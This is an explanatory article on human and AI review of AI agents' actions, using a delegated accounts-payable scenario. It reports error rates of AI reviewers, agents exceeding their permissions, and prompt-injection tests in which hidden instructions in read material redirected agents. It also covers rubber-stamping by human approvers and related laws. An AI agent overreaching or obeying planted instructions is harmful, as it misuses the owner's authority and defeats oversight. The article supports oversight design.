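An AI reviewer can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and on 52 excessive actions, most of which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In a later test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, then gave the same commands to the AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues ran their test on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved and on artificial cases of overreach. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of an earlier Claude Code reviewer on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

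| Test | Harmful or excessive actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | No figure given |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Stress test in BestHub's summary | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

These percentages depend heavily on the difficulty of the cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The stress test's 81.0% includes actions that never reached the reviewer, because edits inside a project skip it. Among the kinds of action it does check, the reviewer still missed 70.3%. OpenAI's 0.9% may overstate wrong refusals, because a user may have approved something that the AI reviewer was right to block.

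The AI reviewer did better on the planted commands than the human testers, who stopped only 13.6% of them. Anthropic relied partly on this result when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often resembles helpful work. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

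In most of the misses Anthropic examined from real use, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared version. OpenAI's reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authority for them, so it also has to interpret what users meant.

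Mistaking a passing remark for permission is a particular problem when the owner is away, because the agent can't ask him what he meant. Suppose he left the agent a note to "sort out the Keller account", meaning an overdue invoice. The agent proposes new bank details for Keller, and the AI reviewer finds the note and takes it as permission. For actions with serious consequences, the reviewer should accept only the grant and the written rules as evidence of the owner's consent.

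Error rates for computer commands can't be applied directly to invoices, but they give an idea of what is at stake. If 1% of the 600 requests during his leave are bad, that makes six. An AI reviewer with the error rates from Anthropic's real-use test would approve about one of the six and block two or three good requests. With the rates from the stress test, it would approve five of the six and block about 118 good requests, which would be worse than having no AI reviewer.

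Even figures of this quality are missing for office approvals. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* acknowledges wrong approvals, wrong rejections and inconsistent decisions on similar requests, but gives no rates. It lists invoice processing as a typical use but warns that the system was not designed for high-stakes decisions that affect finances. An organization could respect both statements by having the AI check invoices against orders and a person approve the payment. Microsoft's guide to multistage approvals also recommends a human stage for financial transactions.

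A company could run the AI reviewer alongside the owner for a month before his leave, recording its answers without acting on them. Twenty working days would produce 1,200 requests, enough to see how many good invoices the reviewer would have refused. Only about 12 of the invoices would be bad, far too few to measure how often it would approve a bad one, so the company would have to add invented bad invoices to the trial.

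Some requests require information that an AI reviewer may not have, however good its judgement. For example, a forged letter giving a supplier's new bank details may look exactly like a genuine one, and phoning the supplier may be the only way to prove the fraud. If the reviewer has only the letter and the supplier's file, it cannot tell which account is genuine.

### Mistakes that agent and reviewer share

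Anthropic uses a Claude model to review Claude, and OpenAI uses one of its own models to review Codex. Models from the same developer may have similar weaknesses, so if the agent accepts a forged invoice, the reviewer may be more likely to accept it too.

The company needs to know how often an AI reviewer misses forged invoices that have already deceived the agent. The reviewer's miss rate across all bad invoices can be much lower, because those include clumsy forgeries that the agent would never have proposed paying. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer misses 17% of bad invoices overall but 60% of those good enough to deceive the agent. If 100 forged invoices deceive the agent, 60 will go through, although the overall rate would have predicted 17.

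One published test comes close to measuring what an AI reviewer adds. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to hide malicious instructions in material that agents read. With unrestricted access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19.03% of the attacks. With the AI reviewer on, 5.83% succeeded, or about three for every ten that had worked before. OpenAI reports a better result, with its reviewer refusing 90.2% of artificial attacks across all categories, but the tests are not directly comparable, and OpenAI has changed its reviewer since. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the reviewer, so that result is little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

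An AI reviewer from a different company than the agent's might have different weaknesses. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, cites data suggesting that AI code reviewers leave fewer comments on code written by an agent from the same product. This is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes, because fewer comments could also mean better code or fewer false alarms. Even two models from different companies would both fail if they read the same convincing forgery and had no other information.

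The information a reviewer sees therefore matters, as does who built it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer so the agent cannot talk it into approving. It also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain hostile instructions. Adding both back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's messages to the user and its tool results, but not its private reasoning.

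Anthropic's approach will need changes for accounts payable, because the reviewer has to read an invoice to check it. The company can still withhold the agent's explanation from the reviewer and let the reviewer fetch the order, the delivery note and the stored account number directly from the accounting system. The company should also decide who may change the reviewer's instructions. Codex users can edit their own reviewer's policy, although a company's central settings override theirs. The deputy should not be able to loosen the instructions for a reviewer that checks payments she requested.

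### Where the law wants a person who can change the outcome

EU law limits when a company can substitute software for the owner in decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented, but in both cases the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

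In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities say that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A deputy who has to accept whatever the AI reviewer recommends would not qualify. Paying a company's invoice is not normally a decision about a person in this sense, but rejecting a job applicant may well be.

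California exempts decisions with enough human involvement from its rules on automated decisions. The test, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If an employer meets this standard, its tool falls entirely outside the regulations, according to Littler, another law firm. A business that does not meet it may still automate the decision, but must comply with requirements that include consumers' rights to get information and opt out. Businesses must comply for significant decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

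Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* says these decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, healthcare, and work, including contractors' pay. An ordinary supplier's invoice is not on that list, but a dispute over a freelancer's fee might be, so a company that does business in California should get advice before it lets an AI reviewer settle such a dispute.

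An absence can bring a company under these rules. Her employer's tool may fall outside the regulations while a qualified recruiter reviews each application, but the employer may have to comply if she goes on leave and the software takes over, or if her substitute approves the results without reading them.

A newer Californian law does require a person to check some automated employment decisions. It became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it will apply from 1 July 2027 to employers that rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A human must corroborate the system's result, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records and interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the result, or finds it misleading,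 the employer may not use it. A second AI system's agreement would not satisfy this requirement, so if the usual manager is away, a dismissal must wait for her or go to a human substitute who can examine the evidence. The EU AI Act similarly requires competent human overseers for high-risk systems.

### Singapore's proposal for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a system that combines limits set in advance with human review. MAS published a white paper on SAFR with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). SAFR covers agents that act on their own, and Fintech News Singapore gives the examples of initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

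Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that institutions have to set mandates and risk limits beforehand and enforce them while the agent is working, because AI agents can act faster than people can practically intervene. SAFR covers what an agent may do, how to check a proposed action before it runs, when to bring in a person, and what to record. It is not binding, and Baker McKenzie adds that it does not anticipate what MAS may require later.

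A manufacturer could use the same approach during the owner's leave. For a new payment request, the order might be:

1. Ordinary software rejects or holds anything outside the grant, such as a change of bank details.
2. A standing rule pays small matched invoices to accounts already on file, up to the weekly total.
3. The AI reviewer checks the remaining invoices against the order and delivery records. It may refer or refuse them, but it may not approve them.
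4. The deputy decides the requests that are left, and can reopen the AI reviewer's refusals.
5. The software checks the amount, the account and the grant once more before the bank receives the payment.

The AI reviewer's mistakes would then delay some payments, but could not by themselves cause a payment to a fraudster. However, the deputy would still have to approve every payment that no standing rule covers. If a trial with planted forgeries goes well, the company could later let the AI reviewer approve invoices up to a low limit.

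## Why do reviewers approve actions they should have stopped?

Even with standing rules and an AI reviewer, many requests still end with the deputy reading a screen and pressing a button. People in that position let a lot through. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the paid testers stopped only about one in seven. There are at least five possible causes:

- Tiredness: the deputy has made so many decisions that she judges the next one worse, whatever it is about.
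- Habituation: the same prompt has appeared so often that she no longer takes it in.
- Rarity: bad requests turn up so seldom that she stops looking for them.
- Automation bias: she accepts the agent's proposal because a usually reliable system produced it.
- Time pressure: she has too few seconds to check anything.

The causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has ten seconds per request. Even an alert reviewer can make a mistake when context is missing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking step can complete something the user has forbidden, and a reviewer who doesn't know this may approve it.

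### What a 93% approval rate proves

Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts. In August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97% and argued that a rate this high suggests many people are clicking by reflex.

Reviewers with a high approval rate may be approving requests they should have stopped, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose six of the 600 requests during the owner's leave are bad. A perfect reviewer approves the other 594, or 99%. A reviewer who approves all six bad requests and refuses six good ones also approves 99%. To tell the two apart, the company has to know how many of the bad requests each one approved.

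Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so these users are capable of saying no. Some of the gap would exist even if people read both with equal care, because a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, while a single command is usually a small and harmless step. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness, because the testers should have refused every one of them.

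A high approval rate can also mislead software that learns from it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference. If the accounts-payable software turned the deputy's 200 hurried approvals into a standing rule, it would keep applying her hurried decisions after she had returned to her own job.

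### What people who supervise agents report

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time.

The interviews contain some evidence of most of the five causes. One participant found it exhausting to read and approve each request. Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and stopped caring. Two paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, as did 31.8% of survey respondents. A participant with three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing and just testing the result.

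The same people become more careful when a request looks dangerous. In the survey, 76.6% check more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when the request is unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but a forged change of bank details is designed to look routine.

All these figures are self-reported by volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities. The researchers did not observe any approvals, but they suspect that more than a third of the volunteers have become careless, since people tend not to notice or admit carelessness.

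*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They cover 158 confirmed cases of harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290.

In 80 of those 105 reports, however, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so the user had no warning to overlook. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough, and six reports fall into both groups. One such prompt asked for permission to run a file called setup.py, a routine step in installing software, but did not show the code that approval would authorise.

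Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but they can't test it with public reports, because people rarely file one when an approval goes well. The reports do show that reviewers can fail before a request arrives, by switching off the approval gate. A deputy could make the same mistake by setting a standing rule that approves everything until Friday.

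### Does making decisions wear people out?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the switched-off prompts to decision fatigue, the idea that each decision uses up a mental resource, leaving less for the next. In theory, a depleted person chooses whatever takes the least effort, which for an approver usually means approving. Psychologists dispute decision fatigue, though many writers on AI oversight treat it as an established fact.

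The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The paper's explanation was that tired judges fell back on the easier answer, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

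Critics soon found other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who do worse at parole hearings, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. Those rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly short ones, which more often end in refusal.

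The size of the effect should itself have raised doubts. If an hour or two of work could reduce a judge's approval rate from 65% to almost nothing, courts and hospitals everywhere would have noticed something similar long ago.

Later field studies mostly found smaller effects. In *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), Linder and colleagues examined 21,867 visits for respiratory infections and found that the odds of a prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. The doctors may have been tired, or they may have been running late and found it quicker to prescribe than to explain why they wouldn't. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) studied bail hearings in a large urban court system and found that release rates declined modestly before meals. If food and rest had restored the judges, the rates should have recovered afterwards, but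 they did not.

In *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) used records from nurses on a Swedish telephone health service, where chance largely determines which nurse takes which call. This removes the main weakness of the parole study, since difficult callers do not cluster at the end of a shift. The results favoured the view that there was no decision fatigue.

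Laboratory evidence for the supposed mental resource is also weak. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues coordinated 23 laboratories that gave 2,141 people one demanding task and then another. The first task had almost no effect on performance in the second.

Lack of sleep does impair attention, but the disagreement is about whether a normal day of decisions makes each later one worse. On present evidence, a company should not assume that making 59 approvals depletes the deputy's judgement. If her 60th is worse than her first, one of the other four causes may explain it.

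### When a prompt becomes part of the furniture

Habituation is a better-supported reason why the 60th prompt might get less attention. When a signal appears repeatedly and nothing follows, people respond to it less and less. Unlike tiredness, habituation is specific to the signal, so the deputy might glance past her 40th identical approval box and read an unusual contract closely a minute later.

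In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed computer security warnings over a working week. Attention to a warning declined as it reappeared during the day and recovered only partly overnight, so it fell over the week. In a three-week field experiment on phones, people also obeyed the warnings less over time. A weekend off may therefore not be enough to make a deputy notice a familiar prompt again.

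Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands may show the same process with an AI agent. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have become habituated, but they may also have been tired, or have reasonably concluded after so many harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

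The miss rate of about 83% for dangerous commands at the beginning of a session matters more than the later decline. A long session cannot have caused those early misses, although the professional testers may already have had years of practice at dismissing dialogue boxes. Shorter sessions alone might raise the deputy's catch rate from 5% to 17%, which would still be poor.

### What happens when bad requests are rare

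If one in every 100 requests is bad and the deputy reviews 60 a day, she will see fewer than one bad request a day on average. Experiments on visual search suggest that people can miss things simply because they are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, roughly as airport staff search a bag for a weapon. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, even though the tools were no harder to see when they were rarer.

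When targets become rare, a searcher may stop looking sooner because most searches find nothing. She may also demand stronger evidence before she says a target is present, which can be rational.

Let p be the probability, after the deputy has read a request, that it is bad. If she approves it, the expected loss is p × L, where L is the loss from a bad approval. If she refuses it, the expected loss is (1 − p) × R, where R is the cost of refusing a good request. She should therefore refuse when:

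**p / (1 − p) > R / L**

For the routine invoice discussed earlier, L was 4,000 euros and a wrongful refusal cost about 150 euros, so she should refuse once p exceeds about 3.6%. If 1% of invoices are bad, she should refuse only when what she sees on the page raises the odds of a bad invoice almost fourfold. If half were bad, she should refuse unless she found strong evidence that the invoice was genuine. A sensible reviewer will therefore approve some bad invoices when they are rare, and the company should not treat every such approval as negligence.

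The same reasoning does not justify approving a change of bank details without scrutiny. The possible loss L was 400,000 euros, and giving a fraudster a two-week window is expensive, while the delay cost about 750 euros. She should refuse when the probability p that the request is bad exceeds about 0.2%, and the base rate for these requests was already 2%. The rarity of bad requests becomes dangerous when she applies the relaxed standard that suits invoices to a request with a hundred times the possible loss.

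Researchers disagree about how much of the laboratory effect comes from poor searching. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. This suggests that people had seen many of the rare targets but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more complicated pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Both kinds of error could occur at an approval screen, where the deputy might never notice a wrong account number or might notice it just after clicking.

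Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed known breast cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. Their situation is closer to the deputy's than that of a student looking for tools, since they were doing their own jobs. Reviewing invoices still differs from reading X-rays, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on payments.

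The rarity of excessive actions cannot explain every bad approval. Such actions were common in Yan's simulated day, and the exercise was too short to tire anyone much, yet people who had to approve every action let about 40% of the excessive ones through. Some may have been happy with the proposed actions, but others probably accepted them because they came from the assistant.

### Why people accept an AI system's mistakes

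Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow the system's advice even though it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have observed both errors with older automated systems in areas such as aviation. Approval gates encourage both errors because an agent proposes only actions that its own checks support, so every request is also a recommendation.

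Experiments with language models show how strongly people can be drawn to accept an AI's answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

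Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that, in an experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy with faulty advice at about 31%, which implies that people working alone scored only about 46%. This 15-point drop is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, because many of the people who followed wrong advice would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

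In experiments, people were more likely to follow an AI's mistakes if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they enjoyed thinking hard about problems. Rewards and feedback on each answer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A coding experiment is closer to an approval gate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised an agent through six small programming tasks. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and on two it had an error that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that a pass did not prove the code met every requirement.

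The participants handed over faulty code in 43 of the 71 tasks with a hidden error. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Errors were common, with four of the six tasks containing one. A passed check was apparently enough to reassure the participants. Seeing "Matched to order and delivery note" could reassure the deputy in the same way, although a forged invoice may match both.

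People more skilled in the programming language found more of the hidden errors, but those who often used AI agents did no better than others. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result fits the requirement that a delegate be competent in the work itself.

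Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 tasks with hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 11 tasks came from just six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the effect holds up, a deputy who becomes more careful after a fraud scare might become complacent again after one good payment run.

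Reviewers also approve some actions they should have stopped because refusing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. On many approval screens, approving takes one click while refusing requires a written reason, which is useful but biases reviewers toward approval.

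Summarising his own research in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people who received direct answers came to rely on the system more over time than people who received help thinking a problem through. When the system later made mistakes, those given direct answers were worse at spotting even obvious ones. This would make a good agent more dangerous to supervise than a mediocre one, because reviewers would learn to stop checking after a long run of correct proposals.

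### Are experts less easily led?

The people in many of these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies, which found no bias, all used experts on work that resembled their own jobs. When experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker.

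*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) supports this more moderate view. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments made with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments, the expert had been right before switching.

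The 7% understates the danger of bad advice, because in many of the 560 assessments the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It is still far below the rate at which puzzle-solvers followed a faulty chatbot. The experts also had to commit to an estimate before they saw the AI's, whereas the deputy sees the agent's proposal first.

She is probably somewhere between the two groups. She knows invoices and will have to answer for a bad payment, which should make her more careful than the online volunteers. But she is covering someone else's work, and some of it will be nearly as unfamiliar to her as the puzzles were to the volunteers.

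### What a shortage of time does

A hurried reviewer gathers less evidence before she decides. In two minutes, the deputy can open the order, compare the account number with the stored one and look for an earlier payment, but in ten seconds she can read only the supplier's name and the amount. Even if she is alert and suspicious, she may miss a forged account number because checking it would take 40 seconds.

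Controlled experiments give mixed evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Time pressure lowered performance, and correct AI advice made up for some of the loss. Faulty advice reduced accuracy with or without the time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates seemed to be further off under pressure. Time pressure may therefore make mistakes worse without making people defer to AI more often.

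The company cannot conclude from the coding experiment that doubling the deputy's time would double the number of errors she catches. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they may have spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the error after they found it.

No experiment is needed to show that nobody can examine a medical claim in about a second. In two American scandals, people signed off too quickly to have read what they were approving.

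### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records the reporters obtained.

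That adds up to about 100 hours of work for 300,000 decisions. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to sign off 50 claims at once. By that account, the doctors approved the software's refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, rather than reading each claim very quickly, as the average might suggest.

Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is simple sorting software that matches codes, does not use AI, and covers a limited number of low-cost tests and procedures. It also says the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. A patient may still receive a bill that she expected her insurer to pay. The speed of the reviews does not by itself prove that the refusals were wrong, since a correct rule produces correct refusals even if nobody reads them. But in that case the rule made the decision, and the doctor's signature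 did not provide a further check.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The court was deciding whether the complaint had a sufficient legal basis and had not yet established what the doctors did.

The case shows the risk of bulk approval in accounts payable. At 1.2 seconds each, the deputy could approve her 60 daily requests in 72 seconds. A "select all" button would make this easy, and the record would show 60 separate decisions under her name.

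### The foreclosure signatures

After the American housing market collapsed, lenders had to file huge numbers of documents to repossess homes. In many states, these included sworn statements from an employee who had personally checked the borrower's records. In depositions that became public in 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, said he had signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking the facts he was swearing to. Even working full time on nothing else, he would have had about a minute for each. The practice became known as robo-signing.

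At DocX, a company in Georgia that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed in other people's names, including that of Linda Green, a real employee. A former colleague told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2011 that he had signed as Green for ten dollars an hour, and that the company expected at least 350 signatures an hour, or about one every ten seconds. Green said the company had chosen her name because it was short and easy to spell.

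According to the US Department of Justice, DocX produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents between 2003 and 2009. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over their foreclosure and lending practices.

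Even an alert employee could not have verified 350 documents an hour, so fatigue or inattention is an unlikely explanation. The managers who set the target knew that verification was impossible at that rate. They needed signatures, and once nobody expected the signer to know anything about the document, it hardly mattered whose name went on it. The head of accounts payable gives in to a smaller version of the same temptation when he leaves his password with his deputy so that payment runs can go out on time.

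## Does a substitute review less well than the owner?

In the cost comparison for reserved decisions, the deputy misses 40% of bad invoices and the owner misses 20%. Both figures are guesses, and there seems to be no published study of how well delegates review an AI agent's actions. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors regularly cover for one another, and from software teams, where some reviewers know the code and others don't.

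### Doctors who cover for other doctors

Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994), in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, studied all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service of a teaching hospital over four months. Staff reported complications confidentially, and three specialists judged 54 of them to be potentially preventable. A doctor from another team was covering in 26% of those cases, compared with 12% for similar patients without such a complication. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds of a potentially preventable complication were about six times as high under a covering doctor. The confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 26.7) because only about 14 of the 54 cases involved a covering doctor.

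Unfamiliarity with the patient may not explain the whole difference. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a doctor on night duty also has more patients and less supervision from senior colleagues. The deputy in accounts payable also has extra work, but she can ask the financial controller in person.

Petersen and colleagues counted a doctor as covering only if she came from outside the patient's usual team. The alternate named in the grant, an accountant from another team, is therefore more like those covering doctors than the owner's deputy, who works in his department. *Building continuity in handovers with shorter residency duty hours* (Arora, Reed and Fletcher, 2014) recommends arranging schedules so that people who know the patients at first hand cover for each other. An owner choosing between two equally eligible delegates likewise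 has reason to pick the one who already knows his suppliers.

Later studies were mostly more reassuring. *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events* (Fletcher, Singh and Schapira, 2016) followed patients at three sites and found no relationship between changes of junior doctor and harm. *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events* (2015) covered 474 hospital stays. Before adjustment, each additional doctor was associated with 75% higher odds of harm, but patients who stay longer both see more doctors and have more time for something to go wrong. After adjustment for length of stay and other differences, the increase was between 14% and 38%, depending on the model, and no longer statistically significant. Only 47 patients were harmed, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

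### When a comparison exaggerates the danger

Research on anaesthesia shows that a simple comparison between owners and substitutes can be misleading. *Anesthesia care handover during surgery linked to worse outcomes*, from Becker's ASC, describes a study of 313,066 major operations. Within 30 days, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist had handed over to another during surgery had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of patients without a handover.

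A German trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022), randomly assigned 1,817 patients to a handover or no handover. A similar set of bad outcomes affected 30% of patients with a handover and 33% without. The confidence interval for the effect of a handover runs from a decrease of 6.8 percentage points to an increase of 1.9, so a 15-point increase is very unlikely in such patients. Long and difficult operations are more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift and so involve a handover, which could explain much of the gap in the earlier study.

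A company could make the same mistake with its own records. If deputies mostly stand in during the summer holidays, when queues are long and fraudsters know people are away, their error rate will look bad even if they review as well as the owners.

The trial doesn't prove that the deputy will do as well as the owner. The second anaesthetist took over a patient whose condition was visible on a monitor, but the deputy has no monitor showing that the owner has agreed by telephone to withhold 12,000 euros from a supplier.

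Farid, Tsugawa and Jena (2021), in *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, avoided the problem of longer stays in another way. American hospital doctors often work a block of consecutive days and then hand over their patients. The study compared patients who arrived one or two days before the end of a doctor's block with those who arrived six or seven days before it. The average stay was 3.6 days, so the first group was more likely to change doctors, but the two groups were otherwise similar.

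Among 597,288 hospital stays, 30-day mortality was 10.6% for both late and early arrivals. In the quarter of patients at highest risk, it was 27.8% for late arrivals and 26.8% for early ones, a result Farid and colleagues treat as exploratory. They could not observe handovers directly, and some late arrivals presumably kept the same doctor, so changing doctors could have a larger effect than this one-point difference suggests.

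If approvals follow the same pattern, the deputy will miss problems about as often as the owner in routine invoices and noticeably more often in difficult ones. That would support delegating the routine invoices and reserving some of the difficult ones for the owner. But a patient's survival depends on much more than one doctor's judgement, so the size of the effect cannot be applied to invoices.

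### A substitute may decide differently

*Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors* (Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of about 3.5 million patients in England to compare permanent family doctors with locums, the temporary doctors who stand in for them. The odds that a consultation led to an antibiotic prescription were 22% higher with a locum, while the odds of a test were 19% lower and the odds of a referral 15% lower. Eight of eleven indicators of prescribing safety showed no difference, and the paper concludes that locums do not perform systematically differently.

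Locums have a worse reputation than this suggests. In *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, a survey answered by 98 English health service trusts, respondents generally rated locums' care as equal to or somewhat worse than that of permanent doctors. The survey covered hospitals and other trusts, not family practices, so both findings could be right.

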